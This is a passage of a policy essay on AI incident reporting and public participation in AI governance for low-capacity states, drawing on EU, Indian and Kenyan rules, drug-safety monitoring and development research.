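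Both databases depend on somebody making the harm public. Most of the recorded African incidents involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, which anyone with a phone can see. Iradukunda thinks harms inside less visible institutions, or spread thinly over many people, are more likely to go unrecorded. If a hospital quietly corrects a wrong dose, for example, no journalist hears of it and neither database records it.

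The shares therefore depend on how much people use AI, how often it harms them, how often anyone notices, and how often newspapers report it. They can't show whether African patients are safer than Swedish ones. If the African share rose after a country set up a reporting office, that might be good news, because it could mean that people were noticing and reporting more of the harm.

### The four parts of a reporting duty

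If a ministry orders hospitals to report AI errors, the order must specify who receives the reports, which errors trigger one, when it is due and what happens if a hospital doesn't file it. Hospitals can ignore the order if it carries no consequence, and the ministry can't treat a report as late unless there is a deadline. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a duty that lacks any of these four parts.

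Across twenty jurisdictions, the study found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting. Eight jurisdictions had none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law. The number of provisions a jurisdiction had on other AI topics was a poor guide to how many it had on reporting. The Emirates had 32 in the other areas studied but none on reporting, and Australia had more than 40 but only two on reporting.

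Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU's AI Act, including one added recently for companies that report directly to the AI Office. The third applies to Brazil's courts.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | Serious incident | Two to 15 days | Fines |
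| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| Brazil's rules for its courts | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| South Korea's guidelines for finance | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system | "Immediately" | None |

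Outside the EU, no AI developer in the sample currently has a binding duty to report serious incidents. Kenya's government promised an AI-specific reporting channel in its 2025 strategy, but had not set one up when Schwab and colleagues completed their mapping in July 2026.

Poverty can't be the main reason for these gaps, since Canada and Switzerland are among the eight jurisdictions with no provision for incident reporting. Canada has an institute that evaluates AI, and the United Arab Emirates has a financial supervisor. Either body could presumably receive reports if its government told companies to send them.

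### Borrowed channels

A government that can't build a new channel for reporting AI incidents can use one it already runs. Schwab and colleagues found eight provisions that send AI incidents through channels for financial crime, cyberattacks, data breaches or online safety. The body that receives these reports already has staff and legal powers, and companies know how to reach it, so this approach could save a ministry with six technical officials years of work.

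India's rule on cyber incidents shows how much an existing reporting channel can offer a state that uses it for AI incidents. Organisations once had to report cyber incidents "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*. In 2022 the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, gave them six hours from noticing an incident or being told of one. The new rule, CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), covers government organisations as well as companies. They can report by email, phone or fax, and must keep their systems' logs for 180 days. Anyone who fails to comply may face punishment.

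The rule thus has a clear recipient, deadline and consequence. It isn't one of the three complete provisions in the mapping, presumably because it is a general cybersecurity rule and the mapping covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. Its main weakness is in defining which AI incidents must be reported. CERT-In lists 20 types of incident, and the only one that mentions AI covers attacks and "malicious/ suspicious activities" affecting AI systems. The law firm Trilegal's *2022 CERT-In Directions on Reporting Cyber Incidents* found it unclear what this includes. On an ordinary reading, it excludes cases where an AI system harms people without an attacker being involved.

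A government can change which incidents must be reported without building a new reporting channel. Israel's authority on money laundering tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion. The reports go through the usual channel, and officials can later pick out the ones that involve AI. CERT-In's recent guidance also lists AI-assisted hacking among the events that organisations must report within six hours, and in May 2026 the agency published *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. But both agencies have added only cases in which someone uses AI to commit a familiar offence, so neither change would cover a welfare or medical AI system that makes mistakes.

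### The Indian proposals

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, examine the gap in India's rules for reporting AI incidents in phone networks. Suppose an operator's traffic software misreads demand and gives one district slower service than its neighbours. Customers lose out, but nobody has broken in and no personal data have leaked. India's 2024 telecoms rules set a six-hour reporting deadline, but only for events that put cybersecurity at risk, and its data protection law covers only breaches of personal data. The EU's definition of a serious incident would probably exclude this case too, because it requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

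One proposal would widen the definition of an incident in the telecoms rules to include biased, degraded or unpredictable service. Operators would have to report high-risk failures, while customers and equipment makers could report voluntarily. An existing technical body, such as the telecoms regulator, would keep the records and could penalise operators that failed to report. Companies that reported in good faith would get some protection from liability. The government could test the scheme on a small scale first, under a provision for regulatory experiments in its 2023 telecoms law.

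The proposal's staffing demands are realistic because it needs no new agency. Its benefits are harder to judge. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that there is little evidence on AI failures in Indian telecoms, which nobody has to report, and that operators in a competitive market may resist disclosure.

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes a national database run by an independent ombudsman and linked to regional and sectoral databases. Software would collect incidents from the news and legal documents. Organisations that use AI would have to report incidents, and citizens could report them voluntarily. Sector regulators would investigate and could fine the people responsible or order them to shut the system down. The paper recommends a new body because India has no agency that handles AI incidents as CERT-In handles cyberattacks.

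India's government seems to be moving towards a mixture of the two. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes draft guidelines for telecoms, power and energy, with a central database. Under the national AI guidelines, the reporting system would work closely with CERT-In and the police, according to Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning India's First Step Towards AI Regulation*. The government's chief scientific adviser also proposed a national database in January 2026, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). Six months later, Schwab and colleagues listed the database among the plans that were not yet in operation.

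### A welfare system cuts off the wrong people

In a hypothetical case, a welfare ministry uses AI to check which households still qualify for a monthly payment. After the supplier updates it, the software starts to treat farm labourers' harvest wages as year-round income. Within two months it has stopped payments to 3,000 households that still qualify. Nobody has attacked the system, no data have leaked, and the software has never been offline, so channels for reporting cyberattacks, data breaches and outages would all miss the error.

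Under a cyber incident reporting rule like India's, the welfare ministry would count as a government organisation and would have six hours to report. But the AI item on the rule's list of reportable incidents wouldn't apply, because there was no attack or suspicious activity. A determined official might try the item on incidents affecting digital payment systems, but the payment system correctly carried out the wrong instruction. Even if the official sent a report, the cyber team would probably look for an intruder, find none and close the case.

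Data protection law offers one channel for reporting incidents. In the EU, it gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to a named authority, which can fine it for failing to report. In India, a breach must compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. If a labourer's family lost money because software overwrote his correct income with a false one, a lawyer could argue that the software had damaged the integrity of his record. If the software left the record alone and only drew the wrong conclusion from it, there was probably no breach. The duty to report would then depend on whether the software changed the record, even though the family lost the money either way.

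Some data protection laws, including Kenya's, also let people challenge a decision that software made alone. That could help one labourer get his payment back, if he knew that software had made the decision, but it wouldn't oblige the ministry to look for others who had lost theirs.

Raju and Ravindran define an AI incident broadly enough to include violations of rights to public assistance, so their trigger should apply. Their plan for a purpose-built channel also makes reporting compulsory for high-risk public systems. But someone must first notice the incident. If the 3,000 households are spread across 150 local offices, each office sees about 20 of them in two months, or one every other working day. Clerks hear complaints about eligibility all the time, and each of these cases would look like an ordinary dispute.

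This last weakness is common. Schwab and colleagues found no rule that creates a body to combine reports about different models or from different users. They note that some financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a shared cause. A welfare ministry could do something similar with a monthly count of stopped payments. The count would have jumped after the update, and officials could have investigated before any clerk recognised the problem as an AI incident.

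### How countries learned to report side effects

Medicines regulators have spent decades collecting reports from busy people who suspect a product caused harm but can't prove it. WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, after the drug thalidomide, taken during pregnancy, caused limb deformities in babies.

Joining WHO's drug monitoring programme is fairly easy. A country's health authority applies to WHO and names an institution as its national centre, along with a person responsible. Once WHO accepts the application, the country becomes an associate member and can use most of the programme's services, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Joining the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2021). The Uppsala centre, in Sweden, runs the programme's operations, including VigiBase, the global database of reports. Members get tools and expert advice,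 and are expected to send reports regularly. The programme has more than 170 full and associate members, covering about 99 percent of the world's population, according to the centre's overview, *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*.

Reports came in much more slowly than members joined. *The Case for Pre-Emptive Pharmacogenetic Screening in South Africa* notes that South Africa has taken part since 1992 and sends more reports than any other African country. By September 2015, African countries together had sent 103,499 reports, or 0.88 percent of the world total. By October 2023 they had sent 415,688, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025). The total quadrupled in eight years, but the rest of the world was also reporting more, so Africa's share rose only to 1.1 percent. A government that judged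 its progress by its share of the world's AI incident reports could also quadruple its reports and see little change.

Poor countries can report problems with medicines, even if their share of reports is low. By August 2022 Eritrea, one of the poorest countries in Africa, had supplied 7.9 percent of the African region's reports, compared with 11.5 percent from Nigeria, which has dozens of times as many people. Menang and colleagues count Eritrea among the countries with more advanced procedures for monitoring medicines.

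### What raised the numbers

In the early years, outside help went mainly into making health workers aware of side effects and encouraging them to report. The largest increase in African reports came in 2021 and 2022, when countries introduced COVID-19 vaccines. Reports also rose in most other regions, so the African increase was probably due in large part to widespread attention to the new vaccines. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from the vaccines and how much from training.

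A randomised trial in Uganda provides better evidence on reporting by phone app. *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025) covers 367 health facilities that treated patients with dolutegravir, an HIV medicine. Staff in both trial groups learned to report side effects on paper and online, and received posters and six months of reminders. In one group, staff also learned to report with the app.

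| Reports per 100,000 patient-months | Without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| All side effects | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Serious | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Not serious | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The app raised the reporting rate by an estimated 73 percent, with a plausible range of 26 to 137 percent, and the effect was still there after two years. But there was no clear increase in reports of serious side effects, perhaps because health workers report those whatever the method. More than half of the facilities sent no reports during the trial, although half of them were followed for over three years. Many reports of serious reactions lacked details that an investigator needs, such as when the reaction began or when the patient started the medicine.

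An app for AI incidents might likewise collect many minor complaints but few of the facts needed to explain them. Those facts could also be harder to supply later. A nurse can copy a medicine's name from the packet, but she may not know which model a chatbot uses or when the supplier last changed it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, warns that investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved or how someone had modified it.

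### Who reads the reports

In medicine, analysing reports and acting on them is a bigger problem than collecting them. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists in 34 low- and middle-income countries. All of them said their country had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 28 percent said it had procedures for weighing a medicine's risks against its benefits. Half did not know what proportion of reports had been analysed. Most safety decisions in these countries followed decisions made in richer ones.

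Lack of skill was only one barrier to analysing the reports. About half of the specialists thought their staff were competent to analyse the data. Interviewees also blamed missing procedures, poor data and the cost of bringing expert committees together. One regulator recalled people asking "where are the fruits" of the data collection, and said the country had started analysing its reports in response.

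Where staff did analyse the reports, they learned things that mattered locally. Eritrean researchers linked a malaria medicine to movement disorders in children and young adults. Ugandan researchers linked the HIV medicine dolutegravir to high blood sugar, which was also the most common serious reaction to it in the Ugandan trial. Rich countries treat few malaria patients, so they might have taken a long time to discover the link to movement disorders. They could also be slow to discover that a chatbot mistranslates Tigrinya.

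For the six officials, this suggests starting with fewer reports and reading all of them. Kiguba and colleagues list poor feedback among the things that discourage Ugandan health workers from reporting, so a nurse who gets no reply to a first report may not send another.

### When the state caused the harm

So far the person reporting has had little reason to hide the problem, but in the invented case the welfare ministry would have to report its own mistake. Schwab and colleagues found that every duty in their sample requires an organisation to report on something it controls. In Brazil's courts and Japan's government purchasing, public bodies report AI incidents to other parts of the same state. That leaves a record, but nobody outside the government can hold the officials to account.

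Medication errors are a useful comparison because a health worker who reports one may be reporting herself or a colleague. *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa* found only 4,205 such reports in VigiBase over 21 years, about 200 a year, from 15 of the continent's 36 national centres. Fear of blame may partly explain the low total, though some centres may not have asked about errors. Patients and other consumers submitted 41 percent of the reports whose source was clear, and a system open only to staff would have missed these.

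People cut off from welfare need a way to complain that doesn't go through the office that cut them off. Raju and Ravindran propose that a person complain first to the organisation and then be able to take the case to a national body. They also want a public register of the AI systems the government uses, including those that decide on welfare. Without one, a labourer who loses his payment may never learn that software was involved. A country that can't afford to set up a new body may already have an ombudsman, a human rights commission or an audit office that could take such complaints.

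Penalties are harder to design. India's AI guidelines separate the proposed national database from any threat of punishment, in the hope that people will report more freely. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had left out penalties on purpose. Leaving them out makes more sense for a nurse who caught a mistake in time than for a ministry that has known about an error for months and kept quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few systems in other industries manage both to learn from mistakes and to hold people responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs, and it suggests a separate system for each. A small state could let staff report in confidence to the AI office while claimants complain to the ombudsman, and only the complaints could lead to penalties.

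### What journalists and civil society can replace

A case similar to the invented one occurred in the Indian state of Telangana, which cancelled more than 1.8 million food subsidy cards between 2014 and 2019. The state relied partly on software that combined records from several government databases and sometimes matched them to the wrong person. An activist went to court, and in 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations. Officials found that more than 15,000 of the first 206,000 or so requests they reviewed came from people who qualified. In 2024 journalists from Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective described how the software had contributed to wrongful cancellations. It took years for the families, the activist, the judges and the reporters to do what a reporting system should have done.

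The Future Society names journalism, social media and lawsuits as the main ways AI incidents come to light. Journalists don't need a ministry's permission to interview a family, and campaigners can recognise a pattern in complaints that a clerk handles one at a time. Both can add what they find to the AI Incident Database, as Iradukunda urges. Where the government both causes the harm and receives the reports, journalists and campaigners may be the only people willing to publish what happened.

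Journalists and independent databases can't do everything an official system could. No reporter can order a supplier to hand over its logs. If a welfare ministry kept logs for only 180 days, as India's cyber rule requires, the evidence might be gone before a story appeared. Near misses seldom make the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that independent databases often lack the information engineers need to prevent a repeat, and that government and industry have contributed little to them. Journalists are also scarce in many poor places, and some governments punish them for embarrassing stories.

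An official system still works better when outsiders contribute. In American aviation, one central system receives most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, but at least ten others add to it. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed. The six officials could benefit similarly by accepting reports from clinics, legal aid groups and local radio stations, and checking them against one another.

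Better reporting won't help much if the office that receives the reports can't act. The Future Society warns that regulators rarely have both the expertise to understand what developers disclose and the legal authority to respond. A journalist who found 30 of the families in the invented case could show that the software made mistakes. Finding the other 2,970 would require the ministry's payment records, and getting their money back would require a decision by the ministry or a court.

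## What happens when participation and government priorities conflict

A family that lost its welfare payment because of faulty software wants the ministry to stop using it, while the ministry may want to keep the money the software saves. A consultation can reveal this disagreement, but someone still has to decide between them.

Three kinds of conflict need different responses. In the first, participants want protection while the government wants fast adoption of AI. Nurses might ask for more tests after the health minister has promised chatbots in every hospital. The two sides could agree on a trial in two wards. In the second, legislators want rules and the people they consult want delay, perhaps because clinics fear fines for errors they can't detect. Parliament could postpone the fines or keep them for the worst cases. The third and hardest conflict arises when the government is a likely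 source of harm. If the police use AI to identify protesters, the protesters have good reason to avoid a workshop run by the interior ministry, and they need someone outside the government to hear their case.

### What governments and others told the UN

The UN spent the first half of 2026 asking people what the Global Dialogue on AI Governance should discuss. According to IT-Online, it received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

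The ranking doesn't show that governments oppose safety, since a government could have put it a close second. Capacity-building can also include safety work. The six officials might rank training above testing because they can't test a chatbot until someone has taught them how. Governments also have to weigh the cost of testing against needs such as clinics, while a campaign group can ask for more safety without facing that choice.

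Government statements in Geneva partly support this reading. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that the theme most likely to produce commitments was universal access to AI, with governments able to set conditions on that access. But a government can care about safe hospitals and still prefer not to discuss how its police use AI. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's statement didn't either, so poverty can't fully explain the omission. Uruguay, like the EU and Australia, referred to human rights law.

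The submissions also can't show what the public wants, because the people who sent them chose to do so. Organisations that work on AI risk are more likely to write to the UN than people who have never used a chatbot, because they have a strong reason to write and staff to do it. There were about eight submissions for each UN member state. National consultations can attract few people too. India's draft AI guidelines drew about 2,500 submissions in 2025, or fewer than two for every million Indians. The UN rankings are therefore evidence that governments disagree with people who follow AI policy, and the wider public might agree with either.

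### Kenya's strategy and a senator's bill

Kenya has experienced all three conflicts within two years. Its technology ministry launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*. The strategy prioritizes agriculture, health care and financial services, as well as tools that use local languages and data. In it, the ministry also acknowledges a shortage of advanced AI experts and gaps in regulation, according to the International Science Council (2026).

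Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent* reports that three activists asked the High Court to stop the government from using high-risk AI until it had filled those gaps, and to compel it to produce a legal framework. On 5 February 2026 the judge agreed that the case was urgent but declined to halt the use of high-risk AI before hearing from the government, according to Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* (2026).

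The ministry was meanwhile consulting on a national AI policy with KICTANet, a Kenyan network of people who work on technology policy. Before the consultation had finished, Senator Karen Nyamu introduced her own bill to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading on 2 April. According to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, she said that the bill would not limit the use of AI and would fill gaps in laws written before anyone foresaw the technology's effects. Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) records that a week before the first reading, senators considered a motion asking the ministry for a policy to promote AI.

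The bill would create an AI commissioner who could investigate complaints, impose penalties and make companies change their algorithms. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. iAfrica reports that people could demand human review of automated decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and welfare, and that the commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those used by county governments. Both provisions could have helped the labourers in the invented welfare case.

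### Who wrote to the Senate

The public had until 5 May, 33 days after the first reading, to comment. People could email their comments or deliver them by hand to Parliament in Nairobi (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*). Either way, people had to know about the bill and be able to write about it, which excluded many of those most likely to lose a payment without knowing why.

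Those who did respond wanted different things. Amnesty International Kenya and a children's group, Watoto Watch Network, asked for more protection. In its *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026), Amnesty International Kenya objected that the bill contains nothing on the particular dangers AI poses to children. To reduce bureaucracy, the Bloggers Association of Kenya asked in *Why Kenya's creative & non-profit sectors are sounding the alarm* for the AI commissioner and the data protection commissioner to work as a single point of contact. It also asked for safeguards for the thousands of Kenyans who label data for foreign AI companies. Businesses had reasons to prefer delay. In its publication *Kenya* (2026), the law firm Bowmans asked whether the bill had come too soon and raised concerns about its scope and proportionality.

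Some submissions drew on the views of very few people. HELINA's *Kenya's Health Sector Calls for Smarter AI Regulation* (2026) describes one based on a survey of 22 professionals, including clinicians, software developers and researchers. A sample this small can't show what Kenya's health workers think, and the survey had no category for patients. The respondents may still have understood the bill better than most Kenyans, and an argument can be good even if few people were surveyed.

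Parliament could reasonably give weight to expertise as long as it did not mistake expert opinion for public support. If few people respond, it may be because they had not heard of the bill, had no time to read it, or thought nobody would listen. An official who takes silence as consent would count all of these people as supporters.

### Fears for political expression

The bill would also make it a crime to create or share a deepfake meant to deceive, defame or incite violence. Offenders could face two years in prison and a fine of up to 5 million shillings, about $39,000. Kenya votes on 10 August 2027, and Nyamu's supporters could point to harm that had already occurred. The Standard's *Governing the Ungovernable* cites a KICTANet estimate that 95 percent of AI-generated deepfakes in Kenya target women with obscene content.

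In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, Orembo (2026) accepts that deepfakes are a serious danger but thinks the bill could punish legitimate speech. The bill borrows its risk levels from the EU's AI Act but doesn't link penalties to them, so a government mass-surveillance system and a satirical picture of a politician could carry the same maximum sentence. The EU's penalties are administrative, and its labelling rules are lighter for content that is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional. Kenya's bill has no such exception, and Orembo recommends adding one.

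Her concern is based on recent cases. In 2024 the authorities charged a student, David Mokaya, over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin, and a court acquitted him only in early 2026. In May 2025 police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer, over a tool she had built to help citizens take part in lawmaking by emailing Parliament's finance committee to oppose a tax bill.

These cases predate the bill, so Kenya could drop it and still prosecute people under existing laws, but a new offence would make such prosecutions easier. The way the commissioner is chosen would also matter. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026), the President would nominate the commissioner from a list of applicants ranked by merit, and the appointment would need Parliament's approval. Both steps limit the President's choice, but a commissioner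 who owed the job to a president and his parliamentary majority might hesitate to investigate the police.

Kenyan groups have also resisted through the courts. In July 2026 they won a High Court case over a law that let a government committee have websites blocked without a judge's approval. ARTICLE 19's *Press Release on Landmark High Court Victory for Digital Rights* (2026) includes statements from lawyers and bloggers who welcomed the decision. The groups won because a judge could overrule the government, which no consultation could have done.

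### The committee's advice and what followed

The ministry published its draft AI policy that summer. Comments were due by 4 August, according to *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (Issaias and Khaoma, 2026). The draft proposes to regulate AI partly by reforming existing laws.

On 7 October the Senate's technology committee recommended shelving Nyamu's bill. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that submissions had called the bill premature and that the committee wanted legislation to wait for the national policy. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, the committee also thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive out local developers. Many of these developers are small start-ups that adapt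 open-source tools and have no legal department.

The full Senate still has to decide on the bill and could vote against the committee's advice. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on Mzalendo's site tracking Kenya's parliament, showed no vote when last updated in August. Whitehead reports that the Senate then listed the second reading for 26 November but had published no outcome by 1 December.

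The government plans its own law. A senior ministry official told MPs in November that the policy would go to the cabinet by the end of December and that work on a bill would begin in January 2027, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* (2026). The ministry also admitted that the 2026/27 budget sets aside no money specifically for AI. Unless the treasury or donors provide some, Kenya could soon have a policy without the money to carry it out.

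The High Court has added a deadline of 13 May 2027 for government action on AI regulation, a date that may have come from the activists' petition. The government would have just over four months from the start of drafting to meet the deadline, and the election follows three months later. To finish in time, the government might shorten the next consultation, which would give opponents a reason to challenge the new law in court.

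People who wanted delay have prevailed so far, but it's hard to tell how much their submissions mattered, because the ministry was already working on a policy and the committee might have waited for it anyway. An earlier bill, which would have made people working in AI and robotics register with a professional body, also never progressed after technology experts opposed it in early 2024. It may be easier for experts to stop a bill than for people to add to one, since Parliament can stop a bill by doing nothing.

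Amnesty and BAKE have so far gained little. The ministry says its law will cover accountability, transparency, discrimination in automated decisions, human oversight and personal data. It did not list children or data workers among the main subjects, though the draft could still include them. The register of government systems and the right to human review, which could have helped people who never wrote to the Senate, are also delayed. The committee could, for example, have kept these provisions and removed the prison sentences.

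### Whether participation builds lasting institutions

Supporters of participation sometimes argue that people who take part in decisions learn to work together and keep holding officials to account afterwards. If so, a consultation could be worthwhile even when the government ignores the advice it receives. The best evidence comes from community-driven development, in which donors give money to villages and help residents decide together how to spend it.

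Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel tested a programme to involve villagers in local development in Sierra Leone, in a randomised trial published in 2012. Half of the 236 villages in the study, which covered two districts, joined the programme, called GoBifo, or "Move Forward". Each village that joined received grants of nearly $5,000, about $100 a household. Facilitators visited over almost four years to help residents set up a development committee and plan projects. They also pressed for women and young people to have a role. For instance, one of the three signatories to the village's bank account had to be a woman.

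The researchers interviewed people in 2,832 households. They also watched how villages behaved after the programme, because people may exaggerate in interviews. In one exercise, they offered vouchers for building materials that a village could use only if it raised some money itself. In another, they let a village choose between two gifts and watched who took part in the discussion.

| Outcome in 2009 | Average effect, in standard deviations |
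|---|---|
| Projects, public facilities and economic conditions | 0.30 |
| Collective action, inclusion and other changes in local institutions | 0.03 |

A standard deviation measures how much villages normally differ from one another. The first effect is substantial, while the second is small enough to be due to chance. Villages in the programme had better facilities and more trade, but they were no better at raising money for the next project, and women were no more likely to speak at meetings.

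Casey and her colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods before they analysed results. They showed why this mattered by picking a few outcomes from the hundreds they had measured. One selection made the programme seem to strengthen local institutions, and another made it seem to weaken them. A donor who reports only that more women attended a workshop could mislead people in the same way.

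The same researchers, joined by Maarten Voors, studied the programme again 11 years after it began. The gains in public facilities and market activity had lasted, and they now found modest positive effects on institutions, so the early result had been somewhat too pessimistic. The institutional effects were still much smaller than the material gains, and Sierra Leonean policymakers who were asked to predict the results had been too optimistic.

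Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed nearly 500 studies of participatory development and decentralisation for the World Bank in 2013. Participants were more often men and tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. Projects seldom created cohesion that lasted after the funding ended. Mansuri and Rao also found that participation organised by a government or donor, rather than by the people themselves, works best when a capable state supports it. This is a problem for states with few resources, which may be least able to support participation where they need it most.

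Benjamin Olken's experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads compared participation with state oversight. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money did little, on average, to reduce the share that went missing. Telling officials that government auditors would definitely check the project reduced that share by eight percentage points. Villagers can see whether a road exists, but they may not notice that it contains too little gravel. Patients might likewise notice that a chatbot gives strange advice but be unable to tell that a hospital overpaid for the chatbot.

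The comparison with AI policy has limits. Villagers in Sierra Leone decided how to spend money on things they knew well, whereas people who comment on an AI bill get no money and may never have used the technology. Sierra Leone's government also supported the programme, so it provides no evidence about hostile governments. The trial did not test whether consultation improves a particular law. Still, years of facilitation had only modest effects, which suggests that a two-day workshop is unlikely to change who holds power.

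### Forms of participation that survive

Participation is fragile if the government can end it by cancelling a meeting. Other forms depend less on its goodwill.

| Form | If the government is indifferent | If the government is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation run by a ministry | Officials may collect comments and ignore them | Officials can exclude critics or use the comments to identify them |
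| Legal duty to consult | A court can cancel the decision, if someone can afford to sue | It works only while judges are independent and officials obey them |
| Council outside government | It can publish advice that nobody follows | It can continue while members are safe and money comes from elsewhere |
| Tests and incident reports by citizens | Others can use them, including hospitals and foreign regulators | Copies kept abroad survive, but contributors may need anonymity |
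| Staff with power to stop a tool | They can act without waiting for the ministry | Managers appointed by the government can take the power away |

Kenya's constitution binds state officers to the principle of public participation, and judges enforce it. The High Court quashed the creation of seven state departments, including the one for science, research and innovation, because the government could not show that it had consulted people properly. The judge also held that "Meaningful participation presupposes access to information", according to The Standard's *Blow to Ruto as court declares seven state departments unconstitutional*. Parliament had invited comments on the people who would run the departments, but she ruled that this could not replace consultation on whether to create them. By the same reasoning, a government could not justify creating an AI office by citing public comments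 on who would run it.

Courts have applied the duty to health projects as well. Pulse Kenya's *High Court halts operations at Laikipia Ebola Quarantine facility* (2026) reports that on 26 November a judge stopped work at a quarantine centre for Americans exposed to Ebola. She gave the government 45 days to publish its agreement with the United States, along with the health and safety assessments. A similar order could help people who want to see the contract and test results for a hospital chatbot.

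Most of these victories concern procedure, so the government may be able to consult people and then make the same decision. Another judge struck down a 2 percent charge for using a digital health system but left it in place for 120 days to give officials time to consult people and justify the amount. Ending the charge at once might have disrupted about 26,000 claims a day. Kahawatungu's *High Court declares 2% HIMS fee unconstitutional* reports that the surgeon who brought the case won no refunds. A court might also leave an AI system in place for a time if a hospital already depended on it, which is a reason to consult people before buying one.

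Failure to consult the public can also undo rules that protect people. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), Kenya's Senate annulled three sets of transport regulations in September 2026 for lack of public participation. They covered school transport, vehicle inspection and commercial vehicles. An agency that rushed through AI safety rules could lose them in the same way. Proper consultation therefore helps rules last, even when officials don't expect to learn much from it.

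A court order also works only if the government is willing to obey it. In June the High Court gave Kenya's President 120 days to correct the shortage of women in his cabinet. He had reportedly not complied when the deadline passed on 28 October (The Rio Times, *Kenya's Cabinet Faces Court Over Gender Rule*, 2026). The government is appealing, so this isn't yet a final refusal, but it suggests that the AI deadline in May could pass without a law. In countries where judges fear the president, a legal duty to consult may have no effect.

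People can also organise outside the state. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* describes a new council of six Africans from journalism, finance, language technology and related fields. It will meet every quarter for two years, commission research and publicly advise governments, but it will not regulate. A president can't dismiss its members, but six specialists are not a representative sample of Africa's people, and neither are those who write to a parliament. The council will also advise on philanthropic investment, so it will need to stay independent of donors as well as governments.

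Published evidence can remain useful after a council has ended. Students don't need a minister's approval to publish prompts that make a model fail, as participants in red-teaming projects have done, and people abroad can use their work even if the students' own government ignores it. But the students need to consider who might see it, because in a country that has arrested people over AI images, a public list of prompts that produce insulting pictures of the president could put its contributors in danger. An organiser could keep contributors' names separate from the prompts and publish through a university in another country.

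If the government is indifferent, the ministry's best chance may be to give participants a role in decisions the hospital already makes. The hospital could let a senior nurse switch off the chatbot when translations go wrong, and ask her and patients' representatives to review the chatbot's errors before each contract renewal. This wouldn't require persuading the cabinet to pass a law. A hostile government could still replace the hospital's director with someone who would withdraw these powers, so the nurses should keep their own record of what went wrong.

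## Fitting the recommendations to a state's capacity, and paying for it

Letting a nurse switch off a faulty chatbot costs a hospital almost nothing, but most of what international bodies recommend costs more. A state that can't do all of it has to choose which tasks to take on, leave to others or put off. It also needs money, and most of the large sums announced for AI in poor countries are still only targets.

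### Five ways to adapt a recommendation

A state that wants to collect incident reports but can't run a full system could scale the task down in at least five ways.

| Adaptation | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer duties | Hospitals report only errors that injure a patient | Officials never hear of the near misses that could have warned them |
| Later deadlines | Hospitals start now, banks in three years | The deadline may pass with nothing done |
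| Duties tied to aid | Reporting becomes compulsory once a donor has paid for staff to read the reports | The donor in effect decides when the duty begins |
| Shared services | Several countries pay for one team to analyse reports | Each country still has to act on the findings |
| Government purchasing only | Contracts require suppliers to report errors | The rule misses private clinics and free chatbots on doctors' phones |

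The best choice depends on what the state lacks. A state short of skills can share a specialist with its neighbours. If a law is missing, contracts can partly replace it, at least for suppliers who want the government's business. Extra time helps only if the state uses it to train staff or pass legislation, and it won't enlarge a small market.

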